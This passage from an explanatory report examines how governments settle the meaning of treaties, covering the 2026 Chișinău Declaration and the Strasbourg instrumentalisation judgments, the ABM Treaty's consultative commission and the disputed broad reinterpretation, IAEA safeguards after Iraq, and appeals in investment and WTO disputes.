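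The governments maintain that the detailed wording of their recent treaties generally reflects what they meant by the brief wording of the old ones. For many of them, that is hard to reconcile with Poulsen's evidence that officials in the 1990s gave the wording little thought. Arbitrators who looked for the original intent, as they did in Pope & Talbot, might find nothing in the files. The governments' statements would then depend on the International Law Commission's more generous view that an agreement about what the parties want today is enough. Most of the old treaties have no clause that would oblige a tribunal to accept such an agreement.

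## Can a political declaration change how a human rights court reads its treaty?

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation in Strasbourg, separate from the European Union. Its 46 member states are all parties to the 1950 European Convention on Human Rights. Anyone who has exhausted the remedies in a country's own courts can complain to the European Court of Human Rights, and the country must comply with the final judgment. A Grand Chamber of 17 judges decides the most important cases.

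Unlike NAFTA's ministers, the parties to the Convention cannot bind their court with a joint interpretation. If they dislike the case law but want to remain in the Convention, they can amend it by unanimous agreement or publish a political declaration, a statement of shared views with no legal force of its own. They have tried declarations several times, most recently over migration.

### How a 1950 text came to limit deportations

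In 1978 the Court ruled on the case of Anthony Tyrer, a 15-year-old whom a court on the Isle of Man had sentenced to three strokes of the birch. Corporal punishment was common when governments drafted the Convention. The judges nevertheless found the birching degrading, reasoning that the Convention is a "living instrument" that they must interpret in the light of present-day conditions. The Court has used this doctrine, its version of evolutive interpretation, ever since.

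Governments complain most about how the Court has applied two articles of the Convention in migration cases. The Convention contains no right to asylum, and Article 3, which bans torture and inhuman or degrading treatment or punishment, does not mention deportation. But in *Soering* (1989) the Court held that Britain would breach Article 3 by extraditing a man to the United States, where he faced years on death row. In *Chahal* (1996) it added that a state may not deport even a suspected terrorist to a country where he faces a real risk of ill-treatment. Because the ban has no exceptions, the danger he poses cannot be weighed against that risk. In *Hirsi Jamaa* (2012) the Court applied the rule to people whom Italy had intercepted at sea. Article 8, which protects private and family life, also limits deportation, but it allows the state to weigh the person's ties against the public interest.

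A government that starts from the 1950 text can fairly say that nobody explicitly agreed to all this. The Court's defenders answer that a state which knowingly hands someone over to torturers shares responsibility for the torture. They also dispute the scale of the problem. Desmet, Sevrin and Spijkerboer (2026), in *How strict is the European Court of Human Rights in migration cases?*, cite the Court's own figures showing that migration accounted for less than 2% of complaints over ten years. This is good evidence against the claim that the Court spends its time on migrants, but it is less persuasive to interior ministries, since national courts follow Strasbourg's rulings in deportation cases that never get there.

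### Brighton, Copenhagen and the letter of nine

Britain led the first big attempt to rein in the Court, at a conference in Brighton in 2012. The Brighton Declaration led to Protocol 15, which amended the Convention's preamble to include two of the Court's own principles, subsidiarity and the margin of appreciation. Subsidiarity means that national authorities have the first responsibility for protecting rights, and the margin of appreciation is the room for judgement that the Court leaves them. The protocol opened for signature in 2013 but took effect only in 2021, because every party had to ratify it. In 2018 Denmark circulated a draft declaration that would have asked the Court to stay out of most asylum and immigration cases where national procedures were fair. The Copenhagen Declaration that governments adopted was much milder.

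The latest campaign began in May 2025, when nine states led by Italy and Denmark published an open letter. Solicitors Journal quotes their call for "a new and open-minded conversation" about how to interpret the Convention, but doubts that it was open-minded because every proposal pointed towards stricter migration rulings. On 10 December 2025, all 46 states agreed to draft a declaration. The same day, 27 of them signed a separate, tougher statement on matters such as the expulsion of foreign criminals, the threshold for inhuman treatment and the "instrumentalisation" of migration, meaning a hostile state's use of migrants to pressure its neighbours.

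The 27 states could write a sharper text because they did not need the consent of the other 19. Without those 19, however, the text could not count as an agreement of the parties under Article 31(3) of the Vienna Convention. The declaration of all 46 had every party's support, but its text was less sharp. BIICL's *The Chisinau Declaration on the ECHR and Migration*, an account of a discussion at a British legal research institute, describes it as "an uneasy compromise".

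### What the Chișinău Declaration contains

Foreign ministers adopted the Council of Europe's *Déclaration de Chişinău* (2026) by consensus in Moldova on 15 May 2026. They do not claim to bind the Court anywhere in its 58 paragraphs. They reaffirm the Court's independence and their unconditional duty to obey final judgments against them. They also acknowledge that the Court has the authority to interpret the Convention, a power they could have kept for themselves under the 1923 doctrine.

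On Article 3, they affirm that the ban is absolute and then argue for caution in applying it:

- The minimum level of severity should remain "high and constant", and states should avoid "unnecessary constraints" on decisions to expel or extradite.
- Poorer health care in the destination country should create a real risk only in the very exceptional circumstances that the Court's case law already describes.
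- National courts should be careful about applying rulings on conditions inside a Convention state to countries outside the Convention.
- Diplomatic assurances, which are promises of good treatment from the receiving government, could remove a risk.

The passage on Article 8 mostly restates the Court's own case law, under which national authorities should do the balancing, with wide discretion on national security, and the Court should have serious reasons to replace their view with its own. The ministers add that when the Court does so, it should show that it understands national traditions, such as how far the length of a prison sentence reflects the gravity of a crime.

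The day before the declaration was adopted, the British Foreign Secretary, Yvette Cooper, announced that ministers would agree "an updated interpretation of Articles 3 and 8". The press took up the phrase, and *Dozens of European nations sign off on new interpretation of rights convention* (McNeil and McGrath, 2026) reported the agreement in similar terms. This description does not fit the text well. On Article 8, the ministers rely on criteria that the Court itself developed, so there is little to update. On Article 3, they asked for the threshold to stay constant. Some ministers plainly wanted change, for instance in how to assess poverty or prison conditions in the destination country, but on these points the ministers suggested that national courts could benefit from further guidance. Their wish to avoid "unnecessary constraints" comes closest to what Cooper described, but they do not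 specify which constraints are unnecessary.

According to the International Law Commission, a declaration's lack of binding force does not prevent it from counting under Article 31(3). The Court's involvement in drafting it should not matter either, since the article concerns agreement between the parties, and no arbitrator helped to draft the NAFTA note. Solicitors Journal nevertheless cites the Court's absence from the drafting as one reason the declaration does not count. A stronger objection is that the text rarely commits the parties to a meaning. Strasbourg Observers (2026), a blog on the Court, finds support for both change and the status quo, sometimes in the same paragraph, and concludes that the declaration gives judges no definite guidance.

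The Declaration also leaves the living instrument doctrine in place. The ministers endorse it twice and note that some migration problems were unforeseeable when their predecessors drafted the Convention. They ask the Court to keep updating the Convention, but with their governments' present difficulties in mind, whereas a government that wanted to restore the original meaning would have attacked the doctrine. Jha (2026), in *Soft Words, Hard Borders*, therefore argues that the Declaration matters for the interpretation it tries to steer, since it changes nothing in strict law.

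The ministers were most direct about instrumentalisation, the subject of three cases then pending before the Grand Chamber. They described it as a new phenomenon that could damage the Convention system, suggested that the Court's idea of a "democracy capable of defending itself" might be relevant, and wrote that they looked forward to the Court's guidance.

### The judgments on returns to Belarus

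In 2021 Belarus began to encourage, help and sometimes force tens of thousands of people, mainly from Asia and Africa, to cross into Poland, Lithuania and Latvia, according to Notes from Poland's *Poland, Lithuania and Latvia violated rights of migrants sent back to Belarus* (2026). Those countries' border guards sent many of them back without examining any request for asylum, which critics call a pushback.

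This was hard to defend under the Court's existing rule. In *Ilias and Ahmed v. Hungary* (2019), the Grand Chamber held that before a state returns an asylum seeker to a third country without examining the claim, it must check whether that country offers an adequate asylum procedure. A year later, in *M.K. and Others v. Poland*, the Court applied this rule to returns to Belarus and found several violations.

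On 24 November 2026 the Grand Chamber made an exception. It defined instrumentalisation as a third state's moving people to a border in order to destabilise its neighbour or the region, where this could put essential state functions at risk. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Responding to realities of instrumentalisation of migration at Belarus border* (2026), returning someone to the state responsible does not in itself breach Article 3, and the authorities need not check whether that state has an adequate asylum procedure. Before a removal, they must still detect two groups of people:

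1. those with evident personal vulnerabilities, for example because of age, illness or disability;
2. those with a specific basis for claiming that return would evidently expose them to a real and immediate threat to life or risk of serious ill-treatment.

People in the second group must produce whatever initial evidence one can reasonably expect in the circumstances. Reports about general conditions in Belarus can support a claim but cannot establish it alone.

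All three states nevertheless lost on at least one point:

| Case | Applicants | Returns to Belarus (Article 3) | Other main rulings |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A.R. and Others v. Poland* | Afghans, 2021 | Violation for one man, removed while an interim order of the Court was in force (unanimous) | Violation of the right to petition the Court, because lawyers could not reach the applicants |
| *H.M.M. and Others v. Latvia* | Iraqi Kurds, from 2021 | Violation for five young children and the relatives with them (unanimous); no violation for the other adults (unanimous) | Violation over conditions in the border zone |
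| *C.O.C.G. and Others v. Lithuania* | Four Cubans, 2022 | No violation (11 votes to 6) | Violations over automatic six-month detention; no violation of the right to petition (11 votes to 6) |

The Lithuanian case best shows how much the rule had changed. Guards returned the four Cubans six times in ten days, and the applicants said they had asked for asylum each time. The Court did not decide whether they had, because asking for asylum would not establish the individual risk that the new test requires. Lithuania itself gave them refugee status in 2023. The six dissenters replied that the Court's job was to assess Lithuania's conduct, not Belarus's. Kurier Wileński's *Litwa mówi o historycznym osiągnięciu* (2026) reports that Lithuania must pay each applicant €15,000.

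In the Polish case, the Court also split over guards who had stopped people at unauthorised crossing points. Four judges dissented, but the majority treated the guards as merely passive. Zaruchas (2026) explains in *A Passive Trap* that this limits how far a state's duties under the Convention reach beyond its own border.

### Did the Declaration cause the result?

In May the governments asked for guidance on instrumentalisation, and in November the Grand Chamber gave them a more lenient rule. The timing suggests that the request may have influenced the court. European Law Blog's *The Grand Chamber's Instrumentalisation Judgments* describes the judgments as a response to the states' concerns.

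But the judges could learn what the governments wanted from their pleadings, without the Declaration. The events took place in 2021 and 2022, and the Grand Chamber heard all three cases on 12 February 2025, three months before the letter of nine. Verfassungsblog's *From the EU-Belarus Border to Strasbourg* notes that this was the first time anyone had asked the Court to interpret the Convention in the context of instrumentalisation. The three governments pleaded an emergency and argued that the applicants had ignored legal ways to enter, according to Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Urteil zu Menschenrechten*. Such pleadings can work without a declaration. In *M.N. and Others v. Belgium* (2020), the Court reproduced almost word for word a joint argument by Britain, France, Norway and Latvia, according to Solicitors Journal.

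The case law was already moving in this direction. In *Awaiting the European Court of Human Rights' Judgment on Pushbacks*, Kamiński (2026) tried to predict the ruling from earlier migration cases. In two of the main cases, one against Italy and one against Spain, a seven-judge chamber found an unlawful collective expulsion, but the Grand Chamber later disagreed.

If the judges had simply been following the Declaration, they would probably also have used its definition. They chose a narrower one, as Heri (2026) observes in *On Instrumentalizing Migration*. The ministers' definition included hostile non-state actors and did not require a risk to essential state functions. European Law Blog traces the judges' definition to a 2024 EU regulation, two years older than the Declaration.

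Political pressure may still have affected how far the judges went. They deliberated for 21 months, through the whole campaign, and dropped a safeguard that the Court had applied to the same border in 2020. Their deliberations are secret, so outsiders cannot separate the effect of political pressure from that of the pleadings. Even a citation of the Declaration would be weak evidence of influence, because the Court often lists Council of Europe documents as background without relying on them. A better test would be a case about a point in the Declaration that no government had already argued before the Court, such as its wording on prison sentences under Article 8.

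### Legitimate dialogue or pressure on judges?

The governments defend the Declaration mainly as a way to preserve the Convention system, arguing that the public will lose confidence in the Convention if it seems unable to cope with migration. Alain Berset, Secretary General of the Council of Europe, made a related case in the organisation's *Außenminister der Mitgliedsstaaten des Europarates verabschieden eine politische Erklärung zur Europäischen Menschenrechtskonvention*. He presented the Declaration as firm support for the Court from countries with very different views, and expected it to guide national authorities and domestic courts. After the judgments, Lithuania's justice minister, Rita Tamašunienė, spoke of a historic achievement because the Court had recognised a deliberate attack by Belarus where others saw an ordinary migration crisis.

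Human rights groups see the declaration as an attempt to pressure judges. One campaigner quoted in Millet News' *Rights groups warn Europe migration declaration could weaken protections* called it "a deliberate attack on the integrity" of the Court. Amnesty International's *CoE* warns of a two-tier system in which migrants have weaker rights than everyone else. In a statement from the UN Special Rapporteur on Human Rights Defenders (2026), independent experts objected in particular to the phrase "unnecessary constraints".

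The governments can reply that they upheld the absolute ban and left the decision to the Court. Its president, Mattias Guyomar, did not sound as if he were taking instructions from them. In *Official visit by a delegation of the Supreme Administrative Court of Poland* (Guyomar, 2026), a speech he gave while the cases were pending, he called the balanced text "a relief" but added that "we remain vigilant". Still, the critics have a good point about procedure. An applicant's lawyers can answer a government that intervenes in a case, but nobody had a right of reply to the Declaration, even though everyone involved knew which cases its paragraphs on instrumentalisation concerned.

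The objection to the judgments themselves is more serious. European Law Blog argues that the Court has in effect let states suspend part of a right that the Convention does not allow them to suspend even in war. Article 3 remains formally absolute, but the threat to the state now determines how carefully guards must look for people at risk. The Court's definition includes the ability to fulfil the Convention among the "essential functions", so difficulty in complying becomes a reason to demand less. The blog adds that the Court did not explain who decides when instrumentalisation has begun or ended. The Court answers that a hostile state must not be able to turn the Convention against its own parties, and that the violations it found show the core protection still works. That protection helps the Latvian children more than an adult in a forest without a lawyer or interpreter, who has to show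 a border guard that the risk is specific and evident.

These critics think the Court itself has now drifted from its earlier reading of Article 3. Grand Chamber judgments are final, so a government that shares this view must wait for another case or persuade all 45 other parties to amend the Convention.

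## How do states settle the meaning of an arms control treaty when no court exists?

Arms control treaties rarely provide for judges like those NAFTA's ministers and Europe's foreign ministers had to persuade, because rival states will not let outsiders rule on their weapons. The parties have to settle the meaning of the text between themselves. If they fail, each acts on its own reading and waits to see how the other responds.

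The United States and the Soviet Union settled the meaning of the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (ABM Treaty) without a court for three decades after signing it in May 1972. Anti-ballistic missile systems shoot down long-range nuclear missiles in flight. Both governments feared that if one of them built a nationwide defence, the other would build enough extra missiles to get through it. They therefore banned nationwide defences and allowed each side two small sites, with at most 100 interceptor missiles at each. In 1974 they cut the limit to one site per side.

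### What the treaty provided for future weapons

Later disputes turned on a few lines:

- Article II defines an ABM system as one that counters strategic ballistic missiles in flight, "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars.
- Article V bans developing, testing or deploying ABM systems or components that are based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile land launchers.
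- Agreed Statement D, one of the *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972) that accompany the treaty, covers ABM systems "based on other physical principles", such as lasers. If anyone created them, the parties would discuss specific limits and adopt them by amendment.

The negotiators expected new technologies to emerge that the treaty did not cover, and they promised to discuss them when that happened. They were less clear about what each side could do in the meantime.

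The American delegation also recorded several statements that the Soviet side had not accepted. In one, it warned that the United States would have grounds to withdraw if the two countries did not agree on fuller limits on offensive weapons within five years. The five years passed without such an agreement. In November 1977 the two governments jointly declared that the treaty was working and needed no amendment.

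### A commission instead of a court

The treaty set up a Standing Consultative Commission, to which each government sent a commissioner, a deputy and staff. The *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of a Standing Consultative Commission* (1972) required it to meet at least twice a year and allowed either commissioner to call an extra session. The commission could discuss suspected violations, ambiguous conduct and possible amendments, but it could not issue rulings and could act only if both governments agreed.

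An early question of interpretation arose over the treaty's ban on testing air-defence equipment "in an ABM mode", a phrase the negotiators had left undefined. In 1973 and 1974, American intelligence noticed the radar for the Soviet SA-5 anti-aircraft missile operating during ABM tests in Kazakhstan. If the radar was tracking the test missiles, the Soviet Union might have been adapting its air defences to stop ballistic missiles. The United States raised the matter in the commission, and the activity soon stopped.

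The United States and the Soviet Union did not agree on what counted as testing a radar "in an ABM mode" until November 1978. Under the Standing Consultative Commission's *Agreed Statement*, a radar is tested in an ABM mode if it guides an interceptor, or if it tracks a strategic missile while working with an ABM radar that is guiding an interceptor. The United States had wanted a broader definition. Its 1972 statement would have counted any radar, other than safety and instrumentation radars, that took measurements in conjunction with an interceptor test at the same range. But the two governments also promised not to test air-defence and ABM equipment at the same time at a shared range, which dealt with the conduct that had caused the alarm.

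The 1978 statement was a joint interpretation, and no arbitrator could ask whether it was an amendment. But the argument continued, and in February 1990 the United States charged that the Soviet Union had probably violated the treaty. It based the charge on its own 1972 definition, though it admitted knowing of no breach of the definition both sides had accepted.

In the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979), Sidney Graybeal, the first American commissioner on the Standing Consultative Commission, explained that neither the American nor the Soviet commissioner could publish its proceedings without the other's consent. He thought this let each side raise a worrying event before outsiders concluded that the other had cheated. He also thought some vagueness helped, since a country can design a weapon around a precise limit. Unilateral declarations, he said,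 were not binding and would not influence the Soviets.

A tribunal, by contrast, gives reasons, usually in public, and can rule against a party that never accepts the result. The commission spared both governments a public defeat, which made it easier for them to stop a disputed activity without admitting fault. But almost nobody outside the two governments and a few congressional committees could follow how the treaty's meaning was developing.

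The commission could not resolve a dispute when one side refused to change its position. In 1983 American intelligence found a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, about 740 kilometres from the nearest border. The treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outward. Soviet officials maintained that this one would track objects in space, which the treaty permitted. The United States raised the issue that autumn, but it remained unresolved for six years. In 1988 the two governments were also due to review the treaty, and instructions in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1981–1988* told the American delegation to argue that the review meeting made the commission's required second session that year unnecessary. A change of policy in Moscow led the Soviet Union to agree in September 1989 to dismantle the radar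 without conditions, at a meeting of foreign ministers rather than in the commission. The Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, then admitted that the radar violated the treaty.

### The "broad" interpretation of 1985

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan called for a nationwide missile defence. The resulting Strategic Defense Initiative explored lasers and other weapons in space. Article V of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty appeared to ban even testing such weapons, but on 6 October 1985 Reagan's national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, announced on a Sunday television programme that the treaty allowed the tests.

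Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, supplied the argument:

1. Article V bans space-based "ABM systems or components".
2. The list in Article II is complete, so a component means an interceptor missile, a launcher or a radar. A laser is none of these.
3. Only Agreed Statement D covers lasers, and it restricts their deployment but not their development or testing.
4. If Article II already covered lasers, Agreed Statement D would be unnecessary.

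The word "currently" is hard to reconcile with this reading, because it suggests that the list describes the technology of 1972 and leaves room for more. Agreed Statement D also calls the future devices "ABM systems", the term used in Article V. The statement also had a purpose under the older, "narrow" reading. The treaty let each side develop and test new technology at fixed sites on land, and the statement made clear that neither could deploy it there without a further agreement.

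Sofaer relied mainly on the secret negotiating record, which he said showed Soviet negotiators refusing to limit future systems. The parts that the government later released mostly contradict this. In September 1971 Graybeal, then a negotiator, asked his Soviet counterpart, Viktor Karpov, whether the wording of Article V covered "any type of present or future components", and Karpov agreed that it did. In December an American negotiator reminded the Soviet side that there could be future systems and proposed the word "currently", which they accepted the next day. Soviet resistance had concerned fixed sites. The record is imperfect evidence, since it consists of American cables and memoranda, not minutes that both sides approved. But all the senior American negotiators except Paul Nitze, by then a Reagan adviser, rejected the broad reading.

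A government that reinterprets a treaty usually claims that the other party promised more than it admits. Here Washington argued that Moscow had promised less than Moscow said it had. In the introduction to a Senate minority staff study in *ABM Treaty Interpretation*, supporters of the broad reading argued that the Soviet Union wanted the narrow reading because it would hold back the American programme. That was surely one Soviet motive, but the chief of the Soviet General Staff had set out the narrow reading in *Pravda* in June 1985, four months before McFarlane's announcement, and both countries had followed it in practice since 1972.

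The Senate had its own claim to the original meaning because it had approved the treaty in 1972 after Nixon's officials told it that the ban covered space-based lasers. Senator Pete Wilson replied that the negotiators had failed to get the Soviets to accept this narrow reading and then told the Senate that they had succeeded, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nunn Assails Administration on ABM Policy*. Sam Nunn, who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, said that if this were true there would be "a first-class royal mess", because the president would have made one bargain with Moscow and another with the Senate. Graybeal had touched on the same problem in 1979, when he told senators that explanations to Congress should not change what the two parties had agreed. The released record largely removes the problem in this case, but it could arise under any treaty that a legislature approves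 based on officials' explanations.

### What the unilateral reading cost

The administration never used its new reading. Within days it promised to keep its tests within the narrow reading for the time being, and in 1987 Congress made that a condition of funding. The new reading would not have helped much, because the first space weapon the programme hoped to deploy was a rocket that would collide with missiles. Such a rocket is an interceptor missile under either reading.

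The disadvantages of the reinterpretation were larger. For nearly four years the Soviet Union refused to conclude a treaty cutting long-range nuclear weapons unless Washington returned to the narrow reading. It attached the same condition to its offers to dismantle the Krasnoyarsk radar, so the reinterpretation gave Moscow leverage in talks over its own violation. There was a less damaging way to settle the dispute. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev suggested in April 1987 that experts from both countries draw up a list of devices that neither could put into space. The two governments already had a working group on permitted activities, but it had produced nothing.

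At home, senators stopped taking the executive's explanations on trust. When the administration presented its next arms treaty, on intermediate-range missiles, the Senate demanded the entire negotiating record. Compiling it was a massive and time-consuming task, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2012). In 1988 the Senate approved the treaty on condition that the United States would not adopt or agree to an interpretation that differed from the one the president and the Senate had shared, unless the Senate or a new law allowed it.

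The Senate wanted to stop presidents from reinterpreting treaties alone, but the words "agree to" mean that its condition also covers a new interpretation that every party supports. A joint interpretation may therefore need a vote in Congress. In 1994 Congress passed a similar law for the ABM Treaty, requiring Senate approval of any agreement that substantively modified it.

### The dividing line of 1997

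The Clinton administration formally returned to the narrow reading in 1993. By then the Soviet Union no longer existed, so it was unclear who the other party to the treaty was. The United States was also developing theatre defences, which protect troops and allies against shorter-range missiles. The treaty banned giving such systems the ability to counter strategic missiles, but it set no figure for where that ability began. Neither government could use the negotiators' intentions in 1972 to settle where the limit lay, because the negotiators had never chosen a figure.

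In March 1997, after nearly four years of talks, mostly in the commission, Clinton and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, agreed in a joint statement to test theatre defences only against target missiles with a speed of up to 5 kilometres per second and a range of up to 3,500 kilometres (Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents, 1997). In September the United States, Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine signed two agreed statements based on these limits, and a memorandum that made the four former Soviet states the Soviet Union's successors under the treaty.

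They also signed new rules for the Standing Consultative Commission (1997). It would still have decided by consensus, but a party that missed a session would have been bound by any agreement reached there unless it objected within 30 days. This would have kept an absent government from blocking the others by doing nothing.

None of these documents entered into force. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements*, the Clinton administration argued that the memorandum on succession was not an amendment, yet said it would submit the whole package to the Senate as amendments once Russia's parliament had approved START II, a treaty on long-range weapons. The parliament approved START II in 2000, but on the condition that it would enter into force only if the United States ratified the 1997 agreements. Clinton never submitted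 them, because the Senate's Republican majority was hostile to the ABM Treaty and some of its leaders held that the treaty had lapsed when the Soviet Union dissolved. Two commissioners had settled a definition in 1978 by signing it, but by 1997 the same kind of clarification needed the votes of 67 senators.

### Leaving openly

The treaty had no end date, but a party could leave on six months' notice if it decided that "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme interests. President George W. Bush gave notice on 13 December 2001, and the withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002. Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)* records that the United States sent the notice to Russia and three other former Soviet republics. It thus in effect treated the states named in the unratified memorandum as parties.

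Bush argued that the world had changed and that the United States needed protection from terrorists and hostile smaller states, not that the treaty allowed the defences he wanted. Because this was an argument about policy, no one had to search the files for what negotiators had said in 1971. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, lists this exit clause among the precedents for an AI agreement, but warns that states may dispute whether a withdrawal is legitimate, as they have with North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

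Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, called the American decision a mistake. Russia declared itself no longer bound by START II the day after the withdrawal took effect, although three weeks earlier the two presidents had signed a shorter treaty on nuclear cuts. The longer-term harm is harder to measure. Russia kept pressing for limits on missile defence, including during the negotiations for New START, the 2010 treaty that has since expired. In 2018 Putin presented a series of new nuclear weapons as a response to the withdrawal, though he would have had reasons to say this even if something else had prompted the programmes. Withdrawal gave Washington in six months the freedom that the broad reading had failed to secure in eight years, but it also released Russia from every limit in the treaty.

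### Nuclear safeguards after Iraq

Nuclear inspection drifted in the opposite direction, with practice becoming weaker than the text. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 requires states without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards, which are accounting checks and inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), on all their peaceful nuclear material. The standard agreement of the early 1970s gives the agency the right and duty to ensure that safeguards cover all such material. But it also limits routine inspections largely to agreed points in facilities the government has declared, partly because countries with large nuclear industries wanted to limit the burden. The agency could request a "special inspection" elsewhere, but before 1991 it had never used this power to look for a hidden site.

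Iraq was a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and passed its inspections. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers there, and they uncovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium for weapons. Some of the work had gone on at Tuwaitha, a research centre that inspectors visited regularly, in buildings they had no routine right to enter.

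In the argument that followed, both sides could claim the original intent. Those who wanted inspectors to search for hidden sites could cite the duty to cover all material, while those who wanted them to keep to what governments declared could cite the limits on routine access and twenty years of practice. In 1992 the IAEA's board did what it could under the existing text by reaffirming the right to special inspections and asking governments to report new facilities earlier. A year later North Korea refused a special inspection, and the board could only report the refusal to the Security Council.

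Anything further needed new consent, so in May 1997 the board approved the Model Additional Protocol, a template for an agreement that each state concludes with the agency on top of its existing one. A state that accepts it must report on activities that the old declarations left out, such as uranium mining, the manufacture of enrichment equipment and nuclear research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can ask to enter any building on a nuclear site, usually with 24 hours' notice, or two hours or less if they are already there. They can also take samples elsewhere to resolve doubts about the state's declarations.

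This fixed much of the weakness that Iraq had exploited, but only for states that agreed to it. More than 140 have brought a protocol into force. Argentina, Brazil and Egypt have long declined, and some of the states that refuse argue that countries with nuclear weapons should disarm before asking others for more. Without a protocol in force, the agency will not certify that all of a country's nuclear material is in peaceful use, though a government that is hiding something may well accept that.

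The IAEA's 35-member board can decide by vote, which the Standing Consultative Commission could not. In July 1991, the board found Iraq in breach of its safeguards agreement without needing Iraq's consent. But the board cannot vote to impose an additional protocol on a state. Iran signed one in 2003 and applied it until 2006 and again from 2016 to 2021, but never ratified it. When Iran stopped applying it, it remained a party to both the Non-Proliferation Treaty and its original safeguards agreement.

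## Do appeals bodies correct drift or add to it?

Nuclear rivals could manage without judges because each could watch the other and respond in kind. In trade and investment, governments let outsiders rule on their conduct, and then had to decide who would check the rulings. One option is an appeals body, which attracts governments worried about drift because the losing side can get an interpretation that strays from the treaty's original intent overturned without every other party's agreement.

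An appeals body makes mistakes too, and its mistakes spread further. Suppose ten tribunals must read the same vague clause, and each independently has a 20% chance of misreading it. On average two will get it wrong, and the chance that all ten get it right is only about 11%. Now suppose an appeals body with a 10% chance of error settles the point for all ten. There is a 90% chance that every tribunal applies the right reading, and a 10% chance that all ten, and the tribunals in later cases, apply the wrong one. The average number of errors has halved, but the errors now come all at once, and no later tribunal is free to correct them. Whether this is an improvement depends largely on how easily the parties to the treaty can overrule the appeals body.

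### Annulment, the narrower remedy

Investment arbitration has no appeals body in operation, and its closest substitute leaves most legal mistakes alone. Under the ICSID Convention of 1965, the treaty behind the World Bank's arbitration centre, the losing side cannot appeal. It can only ask a committee of three, whom the World Bank's president appoints for that one case, to annul the award. Article 52 gives five grounds:

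- a defect in how the tribunal was set up;
- a manifest excess of the tribunal's powers;
- corruption on the part of an arbitrator;
- a serious departure from a fundamental rule of procedure;
- a failure to state reasons.

A wrong reading of the investment treaty is not a ground for annulment. During its financial crisis, Argentina ended a promise to link gas tariffs to the dollar, and a tribunal awarded the American gas company CMS $133 million. In 2007 the annulment committee in that case thought the tribunal had confused two defences, the treaty's own emergency clause and the customary rule on necessity. It wrote that a court of appeal would have had to reconsider the award, but it left the damages in place because it had no power to correct errors of law. In 2010 another committee annulled a $128 million award to Sempra, also an American energy company, over much the same mistake, which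 it classed as a manifest excess of powers. Argentina therefore owed damages to CMS but not to Sempra, and nobody had the authority to decide which committee was right.

### The trade bargain of 1995

Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the WTO's predecessor, a panel's ruling took effect only if every government agreed to adopt it, so the losing government could veto it. Members reversed this rule when the WTO opened in 1995. The Dispute Settlement Body, on which all members sit, now adopts a ruling unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. That has never happened, so adoption is close to automatic.

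Governments created the WTO's Appellate Body to protect themselves against bad panel rulings, because they were giving up their power to veto them. It had seven adjudicators with four-year terms, renewable once, and three of them heard each appeal. They could review only questions of law, had at most 90 days, and could not add to or diminish governments' rights and obligations under WTO agreements. Negotiators expected governments to appeal sparingly, according to the US Trade Representative's *Report on the Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization* (2020). Governments instead appealed about two thirds of panel rulings.

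The new Appellate Body soon showed that it could correct a panel that had gone too far. In 1997 a panel considering Europe's ban on hormone-treated beef held that members' food safety rules must conform to international standards, although the treaty only requires members to base their rules on those standards. The Appellate Body reversed that ruling in 1998, reasoning that one should not lightly assume that sovereign states had accepted the heavier duty. Europe still lost the case on other grounds, but the reversal left all members free to base their rules on international standards without fully conforming to them.

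### What the United States complained about

The United States came to see the Appellate Body as the source of the drift. Some of its complaints concern procedure. The USTR accepts that the Appellate Body generally kept to the 90-day limit until 2011, but says it routinely exceeded the limit after that. The USTR also objects that members kept deciding appeals after their terms had ended, and that the Appellate Body reviewed findings of fact and gave opinions on issues it did not need to decide.

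The USTR has also complained about precedent. A WTO ruling formally settles one dispute between two sides, but in 2008 the Appellate Body held that panels should answer the same legal question in the same way unless they had "cogent reasons" to differ. In the USTR's view, the Appellate Body was taking over the authority to interpret the agreements, which the members had kept for themselves.

The USTR's most serious charge is that the Appellate Body filled gaps in the agreements with obligations that nobody had accepted. One example is the Appellate Body's reading of "public body" in the subsidy rules. The United States takes the term to cover any entity that a government controls, but the Appellate Body counts only entities that exercise governmental authority. This narrower reading makes it harder to act against subsidies that pass through China's state-owned companies.

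### Zeroing

The best-known example of gap-filling concerns anti-dumping duties. A company dumps a product by selling it abroad for less than it charges at home. If this injures an industry in the importing country, that country may add a duty no larger than the margin of dumping. To calculate the margin, officials compare many sales and combine the results. Under a method called zeroing, they count any sale above the home price as zero instead of a negative number.

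Take a product with a home price of $100 and four export sales:

| Export price | Gap below home price | Gap with zeroing |
|---|---|---|
| $80 | $20 | $20 |
| $90 | $10 | $10 |
| $110 | −$10 | $0 |
| $120 | −$20 | $0 |
| Total: $400 | $0 | $30 |

Without zeroing, the gaps cancel out and there is no dumping, but with zeroing the margin is $30 on sales of $400, which supports a duty of 7.5%. American officials defended the method by arguing that a high price in one sale does not undo the harm of a low price in another.

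The WTO's Anti-Dumping Agreement does not mention zeroing. It requires a "fair comparison", and one of its methods uses an average of "all comparable export transactions". In 2001, in India's case against European duties on bed linen, the Appellate Body held that this wording rules out zeroing. In a series of cases against the United States, it then extended the ban to other methods of comparison and to the periodic reviews that set the final duty. It could not rely on the word "all" in those cases, so it reasoned more broadly that dumping is a feature of the product as a whole and that officials may not ignore the sales that reduce the margin.

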